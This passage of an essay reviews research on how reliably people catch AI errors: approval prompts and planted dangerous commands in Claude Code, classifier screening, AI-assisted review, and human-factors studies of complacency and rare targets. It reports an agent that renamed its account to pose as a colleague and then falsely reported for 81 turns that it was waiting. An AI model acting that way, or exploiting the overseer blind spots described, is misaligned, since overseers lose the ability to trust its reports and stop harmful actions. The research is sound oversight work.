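Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex.

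Users may well approve prompts without reading them, but the approval rate alone can't show it. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Real users approved a smaller share than either, so on this assumption they rejected nearly all of those prompts for reasons other than danger, such as wanting the agent to try a different approach. The approval rate is 100% minus the override rate, so both measures have the same weakness.

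Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting a task. This suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands, but not necessarily that they catch more errors. Users can also reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted.

The approval rate also leaves out every action that runs without a prompt, so it doesn't cover dangerous commands that users had no chance to reject. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

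### Planted dangerous commands

Anthropic's August article also describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers rejected it, an interception rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

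Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind its "auto mode", which checks an agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers rejected only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about. They were also working on code that wasn't theirs, and developers might read the prompts more carefully when their own files are at risk. But real dangers are often less obvious than the commands in this test. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so there is no false-override rate to compare with the 13.6%. The company also published the result to support a change to its own product. Even so, these reservations probably don't make 13.6% a reassuring figure.

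Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

People did much better in a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players had 60 seconds to approve or deny a coding agent's commands, about 34% of which were dangerous. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught 66.3% of the dangerous commands.

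| Type of dangerous command | Missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Making a lasting change to the system, such as adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored passwords | 35.0% |

This evidence is informal because the players chose to take part, could presumably play more than once, and had an artificial time limit. They could also catch threats easily by denying commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked a harmless command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time.

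The game's players knew they were looking for threats and saw one in about every three commands. Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session and had no reason to expect it. That difference probably explains much of the gap between 66% and 14%. A developer's situation at work is much closer to that of the testers.

The most frequently missed command, `npm run analyze`, shows why approving single steps is hard even for an attentive person. It runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. The script's contents were visible in the agent's history just above the prompt, but players approved the command 64.7% of the time. In real work, an agent could have changed the script many steps earlier, and the user would have to check the edited files to find out.

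### When an AI helps people check

One response to these low rates is to give the overseer an AI assistant. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 questions with known answers and 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. The questions covered facts, reasoning, values, bias, deception by AI models and unsafe actions by agents. About a fifth involved agents.

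Some people answered without help. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, in random order, each with a short rationale. In a third arrangement, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller parts, suggested answers to the parts where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the person. Shi and colleagues took the most common answer among three people as a committee's verdict.

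Committees without help were right on 62.5% of the questions, and committees that saw Sonnet's suggestions were right on 61.7%. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, however, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with its suggestions. On the questions it got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points.

The average barely shows the fall because Sonnet was right on nearly two-thirds of the questions, and a small gain on those almost cancels the large loss on the rest. The table gives the percentages as results per 1,000 questions.

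| | Committee right where Sonnet was right (653 questions) | Committee right where Sonnet was wrong (347 questions) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| With Sonnet's suggestions | 546 | 71 | 617 |

The committees with suggestions agreed with 48 more of Sonnet's right answers and corrected 56 fewer of its wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than one point, so an organisation that tracked only that figure would not notice that it had lost almost half of its corrections.

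Sonnet alone got 653 right, so replacing its answers with either committee's would have added errors. The committees were still valuable because they got some questions right that Sonnet got wrong. Someone who always knew which to believe could have reached 780 right answers out of 1,000 by choosing between Sonnet and the unaided committee, but only 724 by choosing between Sonnet and the assisted one. But the methods Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between person and AI did no better on average than always using the more accurate of the two.

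Gemini's help had a similar effect on corrections. On the questions Gemini got wrong, committees were right 36.2% of the time without its help and 21.8% with it. But with help they gave far fewer wrong answers to the questions Gemini got right, and their overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, about one point above Gemini's own. The help still does more harm than good if the errors committees no longer catch are the dangerous ones.

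In one set of questions, people judged whether an agent's plan was safe, a task close to approving an action before it runs. Committees without help recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. This fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's help, though accuracy on the safe plans rose.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect. They collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. Only 11 people judged the agents' plans without help, compared with 21 who saw Sonnet's suggestions and 43 who had Gemini's help. Each group made three judgements for each of 640 plans, so the unaided people judged about 175 plans each and the Gemini group about 45. A few careful people, or more practice, could explain some of the difference.

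The questions that Sonnet "got wrong" are also the ones it answered incorrectly on its own, not necessarily the ones where it gave people wrong suggestions. On two sets of factual questions, Sonnet could search the web when answering on its own but not when helping people. On one of those sets, committees with Sonnet's suggestions were 26.3 points less accurate than committees without them. This gap may reflect poor suggestions more than people's deference to good ones.

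Other details do point to deference. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test about lying AI models and 16% on a test about values. They did not know which answer Sonnet preferred, so perhaps the wrong answer came with the more convincing explanation.

The work follows *Human-AI Complementarity*, the fact-checking study led by Rishub Jain in which people did best when they saw the AI's evidence without its verdict. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues that Jain also led, came between the two. Participants saw an AI's two most likely answers to 191 questions on which the AI had low confidence, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by a statistically significant 17.4 points where the AI was right,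 and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, where the AI was wrong. So AI help does not always reduce the number of corrections, but nothing in this line of work suggests that showing people an AI's answer makes them much better at catching its errors.

### Reviewing finished code

Reviewers of finished code often rely on automatic tests, which check whether the code gives the expected results on examples. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined what people do when the tests pass but the code is wrong. Their 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a visible defect, which made the tests fail and brought up a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect that the tests missed. The researchers had told participants that the tests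 covered only basic functions.

Participants readily found the visible defects, as expected, since they needed a passing test to hand in the work. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager could not have used these ratings to decide which code needed a second look.

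Carelessness in the ordinary sense was not the main reason. In nearly every task, participants did some checking beyond the required test.

| How far the participant got | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Started the task | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
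| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28. Defects most often went unfixed because participants never saw any sign of an error. For instance, one task was to calculate a customer's balance from charges and refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero, but participants first had to think of refunds as a possible source of error.

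Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. Success rates varied even more by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The overall 39% therefore depends on which six defects were used, and a different set could easily have produced 20% or 60%.

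Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second half, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. A recent visible failure may also have made them more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the effect is uncertain.

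The tasks were short, and participants had little reason to care about the code. Some said they would check more carefully if the stakes were higher. Professional reviewers would also have colleagues and better tests, but they would have to find defects in far more code. The experiment had no group that wrote the programs by hand, so it can't show how many of the same mistakes people would have made themselves.

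AI help looks more promising in a study of scientific work. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into research that their AI system had carried out and asked people to find them. Some reviewers had only the paper and code, while others could also question an "audit agent", an AI with access to the full record of the research. The proportion of reviewers' findings that matched an inserted error was nine times as high with the audit agent, so it was at most about 11% (a ninth of 100%) without it.

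The audit agent could point reviewers to particular records and rerun an analysis, whereas Sonnet in the experiment by Shi and colleagues offered ready-made answers. This fits the earlier finding that evidence helps people more than verdicts do. But the reviewers with an audit agent also had access to much more information, and the agent was good at finding inserted errors on its own. The result supports using such a tool, but it doesn't show how much the human reviewers added.

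In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 data analysts to evaluate a policy with a coding agent. At four points, the analysts had to choose between two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Neither option was wrong, so the study measured how often people defer to an agent rather than how often they catch its errors. When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Overseers' own accounts of their decisions may therefore reveal little about how much they relied on the AI.

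### Checking fewer steps

If people stop reading after dozens of prompts, they may catch more errors when shown fewer. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to step in when it matters rather than approving every action.

The figures for the auto mode classifier suggest how screening actions first could help human reviewers. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. A person who reviews every action and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones will stop one or two. Now suppose the classifier checks the actions first and passes only suspicious ones to the person. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it flags 0.4% of ordinary actions, which would be four here. If it also flags 89% of the dangerous ones, the person has about 13 actions to judge. They would need to stop only about 15% of the dangerous actions they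 see to match the person who reviews everything, and with so few to judge, they could probably do much better.

Auto mode usually blocks a flagged action without asking anyone. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user, and the software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This may well be safer than relying on an inattentive user, but human overseers no longer catch most of the errors it stops.

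Experienced users already check more selectively. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which Anthropic sees as a sign of active monitoring. Many interruptions, like many disengagements in self-driving cars, don't involve anyone catching an error. Only 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and others happened because the agent was slow or the user wanted to take the next step personally.

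Selective checking works only if someone can tell in advance which actions deserve attention. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking for approval of only those actions would remove more than 99% of approval prompts. But it would let through a harmless-looking edit that makes a later command dangerous, like the script in the browser game.

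In a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people can't reliably catch agents' errors from the output alone and need to follow the work as it happens. They accept that current agents make this very hard, because the agents produce more information than a person can read and ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention. They also worry that people who delegate their work will lose the skills they need to check it. They propose redesigning agents around the overseer's needs, with pauses at important moments and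 displays that help people understand what the agent is doing.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who checked only the result would see that the agent had not downloaded the code, but could easily overlook the renamed account.

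Wang and colleagues used an AI to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs like this one. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run, long before its effects were visible. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The agents almost always ignored this evidence, but a person who looked at the right moment could have found it. The study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often similar warning signs appear in successful runs, where checking them would waste the overseer's time.

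These results are a reason to check early, and users do seem to read plans more closely than commands. But even a perfect review of the opening plan would have caught at most 37 of the 95 errors (39%). Those 37 began when the agent received its task or decided what to do, and some of those decisions came after work had started. The other 58 began later, for instance when the agent carried out a step or misread a result.

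## How workload, trust and automation level change the rate

Testers stopped 14% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted in a coding agent's permission prompts, and drivers on Volvo's test track avoided 72% of the obstacles that their cars did not respond to. The two experiments differed in the people, the task, the time available and how obvious the error was, so comparing them can't show why one rate is higher. To find a cause, researchers have to change one factor and keep the others the same. Many such experiments come from aviation research and the psychology of visual search. They test people who supervise simple automatic systems or look for objects in pictures, so they are better evidence about human attention than about any particular AI product.

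### Workload

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested 40 people on a desktop flight simulation. An automatic system watched the aircraft's gauges and corrected faults, and participants had to catch the faults it missed. They did this very well when it was their only job. When they also had to steer and manage the fuel, people whose system missed a constant share of faults caught far fewer of those misses than people whose system alternated between missing more and missing fewer. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

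*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this kind with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 gauge faults. The system usually caught a fault, turned on a red light and corrected it within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press the right key. The researchers had told participants that the system was not completely reliable and that catching its misses was part of the job.

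The system missed two faults in every block for some participants, seven in every block for others, and alternated between two and seven for the rest. The alternating group was soon catching more than 80% of the misses, while the catch rate among participants with a constant number of misses stayed low for as long as the system was running.

Both groups did the same three jobs for the same length of time, so tiredness alone can't explain the gap. The number of misses doesn't explain it either, because people who faced seven per block did no better than people who faced two. But each of those subgroups had only about six people, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The researchers attribute the result to complacency. On this account, people decide early how well a system works and stop checking it closely if nothing changes their minds. The constant group didn't steer or manage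 fuel any better than the alternating group, so neglecting the gauges didn't visibly improve their other work.

A less reliable system with an alert overseer can let fewer faults through than a more reliable one with a complacent overseer. The alternating system missed an average of 4.5 faults per block. If people caught 80% of those, about 0.9 got through. The better constant system missed only two, but its overseers would have had to catch 55% of them to match that. Making an AI system erratic on purpose would still be risky, because the benefit depends on the overseer catching most of the extra errors.

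When the researchers switched the automatic system off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group caught more faults, but still fewer than the alternating group. Participants in the heart-sound study were similarly slow to recognise when an AI that had started out well became wrong every time.

In a companion experiment, also with 24 people, software took over one of the three jobs at a time. This improved people's manual steering and gauge monitoring, although the monitoring benefit faded with practice. They supervised the automated job less well. The researchers had built small deviations into it, and participants reported 50% of them when the software was steering, 40% when it was monitoring the gauges and 25% when it was managing the fuel. They reported these from memory, so forgetting probably lowered all three figures.

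These experiments tested the effect of competing tasks, which may differ from the effect of having more outputs to check. In the study of primary care alerts, clinicians accepted a smaller share of reminders when they received more of them per visit, but the number of patients they saw made no difference.

### Rare errors

Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

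The usual explanation is that people want more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. A blurred shape in a suitcase might be a gun or a hairdryer. If half of all suitcases contain a gun, the shape probably is one, so it makes sense to raise the alarm. If only one in 100 does, the same shape is probably a hairdryer, so people wait for a clearer sign. They then raise fewer false alarms but miss more guns. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, adds that people seem to give up sooner on images where they have found nothing.

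Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who searched for tools among pictures of toys, food, clothing and birds. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections possible | False alarms, no corrections possible | Tools missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
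| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

The figures for people who couldn't correct their answers fit a change of threshold remarkably well. Signal detection theory separates the threshold from the ability to tell targets from everything else, which it measures as:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Applied to the group averages in the table, the formula gives a *d′* of about 3.7 at all three frequencies. People therefore distinguished tools from other objects about equally well at each frequency, but they required more evidence to answer yes when tools were rare.

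A higher threshold can reduce the total number of errors while increasing misses. In 1,000 images with 20 tools, people who missed 31% of tools and raised false alarms on 0.06% of the other images would make about 7 errors, about 6 of them misses. If they had kept their habits from the 50% condition, they would have made about 9 errors, with about 2 misses and 7 false alarms. The higher threshold therefore does more harm than good if a miss is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. In a real baggage check, a missed gun is clearly much worse than that.

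The corrections complicate this explanation. When tools were rare, people who could reverse an answer missed 27% of the tools at first but only 10% after corrections, with almost no more false alarms. They had evidently seen many of the tools but pressed "no" out of habit before they could stop themselves. Even after corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10% as tools became rarer. That rise was not statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out a real effect.

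A chance to correct an answer helps an overseer only if the decision hasn't yet taken effect. A moderator who immediately regrets approving a post can usually reverse the decision, but a programmer who approves a command to delete files may have no time to do so. Making people slow down is less promising, because Wolfe's group later penalised participants for answering too fast and still found high miss rates. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that the penalties may have distracted people or led them to delay the search instead of searching longer.

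Slow, expert work may also be less vulnerable. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 radiology study in which the frequency of disease did not significantly affect how accurately readers detected it. X-ray readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image and assess fewer than 100 a day, while baggage screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag. Approving an agent's commands one after another is probably closer to baggage screening, so the laboratory results are more worrying for that task than for radiology.

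Real AI errors can be much rarer than 1 in 100, and the miss rate seems to keep rising as targets get rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that the detection rate fell by a similar amount with each tenfold drop in frequency, and that this logarithmic relationship accounted for 92% of the variation.

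The game's players were looking for many kinds of item at once, so they regularly found common ones even while missing the rare ones. An overseer who often corrects an AI scribe's spelling of drug names could also miss rare errors. The corrections show that the overseer is reading the notes, but they are weak evidence that he or she would notice an invented allergy that appears once in several thousand notes.

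### Trust

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people check a machine less carefully than a colleague. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI grading system had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

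The suggested mark was always three points away from the fair mark. The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were from the fair mark on average.

| Suggested mark | Error left when a colleague gave it | Error left when an AI gave it | Adjusted difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 more with AI (0.10 to 0.50 more) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | 0.11 less with AI (0.63 less to 0.41 more) |

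When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers left 22% more of the error uncorrected if they believed the mark came from an AI rather than a colleague, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers. Without this adjustment, the increase was 14%. The adjusted difference equals a tenth of the original three-point error, so it is real but modest. Teachers left almost half of the error uncorrected even when they believed a colleague had made it. No group marked the same work without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of that remaining error came from the suggestion.

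The results can't be converted into an interception rate, because an average error of 1.5 points could mean that half the teachers kept the 5 and half corrected it fully, or that all of them moved it halfway.

For lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference. Teachers may still have treated the AI and the colleague differently, because the 95% range is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues did find a significant difference between the label's effects on harsh and lenient marks when they analysed all the teachers together.

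The teachers' stated opinions would have been a poor guide to their behaviour. They generally rated the AI grader less favourably than the colleague. When asked afterwards how willing they were to let AI grade, they averaged −1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. By contrast, Volvo's drivers who hit the obstacle reported more trust in the car than those who avoided it. To find out whether staff defer to an AI, an organisation should therefore look at what they do with its wrong answers, because surveys of trust may mislead in either direction.

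Why the teachers deferred to the harsh AI is less clear. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI's perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect and its perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares overlap, since they add up to more than 100%. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of perceived ability. Teachers considered the AI less able than a colleague even when the mark was harsh, but the explanation depends on the AI label making the grader seem more able. Teachers answered the questions about ability and responsibility after marking the work, so some may have been justifying their earlier decisions.

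The label's effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. These comparisons are tentative because some groups' ranges overlap.

People can also trust an AI too little. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of how likely a statement was to be true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone, so they must have replaced some of its correct answers with wrong ones. Telling such people to be more sceptical might help them catch more errors, but they would probably also override more correct answers.

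### Level of automation

Automation can take over four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, software might flag abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or control the pump that delivers a drug. The level of automation is higher when the machine does more within a stage or takes over a later one.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis that members of the group published in 2014, which covered 18 studies. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that a higher level of automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails.

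The meta-analysis ranked the levels of automation in each study from lowest to highest and calculated how closely the results followed that order. A correlation of +1 means the result rose consistently with automation, −1 means it fell consistently, and 0 means there was no overall trend.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
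| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The trade-off was steepest in six studies where the higher level of automation included choosing the action and the lower level only provided information. In those studies, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This may be because people who choose actions themselves have to keep track of what is happening. But the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, because the other four didn't measure performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, worked on both experiments.

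The correlations also don't show how many more errors people made, since a small but consistent decline in performance could produce the same correlation as a large one. Performance after a breakdown also differs from an interception rate, because people in those tests had to do the job by hand once the automation had stopped, whereas an overseer usually has to notice that a machine is wrong while it appears to be working. The awareness measure is a little closer to an interception rate, since it included cases where people followed wrong advice or missed something the automation failed to flag, but it combined these with questionnaires and other tests.

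In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the 18 studies tested students on laboratory tasks. Only four used other participants, and one of those gave military staff a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the pattern may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but see little evidence of it in complex work.

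A single scale of automation levels may not describe real systems. Several airlines abandoned their rigid definitions of these levels because pilots use features such as the autopilot and automatic throttle in many combinations. It is often impossible to say which combination is more automated.

In their own experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator. Higher levels of automation didn't worsen the operators' handling of faults and seemed to improve their awareness. Wickens and colleagues reply that the fault was a plant valve that failed to close, while the software guiding the operators kept working. This is a strong objection if the question is how well people catch a machine's errors, because good software may well help an operator deal with a broken valve, but that doesn't show whether the operator would notice if the software recommended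 the wrong step.

Wickens and colleagues also point out that the experiment had only eight crews in each condition, and that the operators reported feeling more out of touch at higher levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning remain sceptical in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). Neither side has shown how the level of automation affects the share of errors that professionals catch in complex work.

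### Incentives

Participants in an experiment usually know that checking is the task. At work, an employer often can't tell whether an overseer checked an output or just approved it. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to check an AI becomes more expensive as it makes fewer errors. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

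A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose checking an output takes effort that the overseer values at 50 cents, and catches 80% of errors without spoiling any correct outputs. The employer can see only whether the final output is right, and pays a bonus if it is. Checking is worthwhile for the overseer only if the bonus is large enough:

bonus ≥ *c*/(*e*·*d*)

Here *c* is the cost of checking, *e* is the AI's error rate and *d* is the share of errors that a check catches.

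| AI error rate | Chance of the bonus without checking | Chance of the bonus with checking | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 99% | $12.50 |
| 1% | 99% | 99.8% | $62.50 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.98% | $625 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, the employer would have to offer $625 for every correct output, even though nearly all of them would have been correct anyway. Paying $625 only when the overseer finds a real error would cost about 50 cents per output on average. But the overseer would typically have to check 1,250 outputs to earn one payment, and would have an incentive to report errors that didn't exist.

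According to Wharton, a rational manager might delay using better AI, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Bastani and Cachon's research suggests that an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others would be better, because people could concentrate on the weak ones. This is compatible with the flight simulation, where changing reliability kept people alert, because those participants couldn't tell which faults the system would miss and had to watch all the gauges. Someone who knows where an AI tends to fail can safely check less.

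This is an economic argument, not a measurement of how many errors people miss. Doctors and test drivers have reasons to check besides pay, such as the fear of hurting someone. Still, effort matters in some settings. In the labelling experiment with 2,784 people, participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work.

### Loss of skill

Overseers can also become less able to recognise errors, even if they are willing to look for them. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. Operators get less practice as a machine does more, so they are least prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents. Beginners may be at greater risk than experts, because someone who learns a job with AI may never learn enough to check it.

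Mitchell and colleagues cite research on reduced critical thinking, including early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show weaker brain connectivity. This evidence makes the concern plausible, but brain connectivity during essay writing doesn't measure how many AI errors a person would catch.

The Polish colonoscopy study provides more direct evidence of declining skill, though it had no control group. The endoscopists' detection rate without AI fell by a relative 21% after their centres introduced AI. If they had lost skill, they would probably also find fewer of the growths that an AI fails to flag, but the study didn't measure that.

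Very short periods of automation seem to do little damage to people's skills. In the companion experiment by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, people who went back to doing a task themselves after ten minutes of automation did it about as well as before. But with six people per group, the experiment could have detected only a large decline, and a skill is unlikely to fade in ten minutes anyway. A convincing test would randomly assign professionals to work with or without AI for months. Both groups would then do the same cases without AI, to measure their skill, followed by cases with known AI errors, to measure how much any loss of skill affects the interception rate.

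Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them work that keeps their skills in use. If people only move from supervising one AI to supervising another, rotation might help their attention but not preserve their skills.

### Comparing the factors

| Factor | Effect on catching errors | Size | Setting | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
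| Competing jobs | Lower, if the automation's reliability is constant | Very good detection with one job, much worse with three | Flight simulation | Moderate: controlled, but small and old |
| Constant instead of changing reliability | Lower, if people have other jobs | Below the 80% or more that people caught with changing reliability | Flight simulation | Moderate: controlled, but small and old |
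| Rare errors | Lower | Misses rise from 7–10% to about 30% as targets become rare | Picture searches by volunteers | Strong for quick searches, weak for slow expert work |
| AI label on a harsh mark | Lower | 22% more of the error left | Online experiment with teachers | Fairly strong for this task, weak on the reason |
| AI label on a lenient mark | No clear effect | From 0.63 points less error left to 0.41 more | Online experiment with teachers | Inconclusive |
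| Higher level of automation | Probably lower | Correlation of −0.34 with performance by hand after a breakdown | Mostly students in laboratories | Weak and disputed |
| Poor incentives | Lower in theory | Unknown | Economic argument | Weak |
| Loss of skill | Probably lower | 21% relative drop in finding growths without AI | Four Polish centres | Weak: no control group |

The sizes of the effects in the table cannot be compared, because each study measured something different. The factors also tend to change together. When an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, and overseers have more reason to trust it, less to gain from checking it and less practice at correcting it. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. If doctors catch a smaller share of errors after a software upgrade, any of these changes could be the cause.

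Even controlled experiments don't always separate the effects of workload, trust and automation level. In the heart-sound study, the AI became less reliable as participants became more tired. Testers of the coding agent caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, when they were more used to approving prompts but had also been working longer. Driver assistance makes driving less demanding, which should leave more attention for supervision, but drivers may use that attention to look at a phone.

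Several of these conditions were present in Uber's test car in Tempe. The operator was alone, had a second job to do and knew the route well, and her managers rarely checked the camera footage. The car's data show how long she looked away, but not how much each condition contributed.

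## What near-miss records and planted errors reveal

Experiments can show what raises or lowers the interception rate, but an employer also needs to know how many errors its own overseers catch. Medicine and aviation have long collected reports of near misses, partly because serious accidents are too rare to learn much from. *Understanding nurses' experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites an estimate that near misses are about 7,700 times as common as serious medical accidents. An employer can measure its overseers' interception rate more directly by planting errors, as airports do to test baggage screeners during normal work.

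### What a count of near misses means

The number of reported near misses depends on how many errors occur, how many of them people catch, and how many catches they report. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 errors in a year, and its overseers catch 40% of them and report 10% of those catches. The table shows three ways the number of reports could double the following year.

| | AI errors | Caught | Missed | Share of catches reported | Near-miss reports |
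|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 10% | 40 |
| AI makes more errors | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 10% | 80 |
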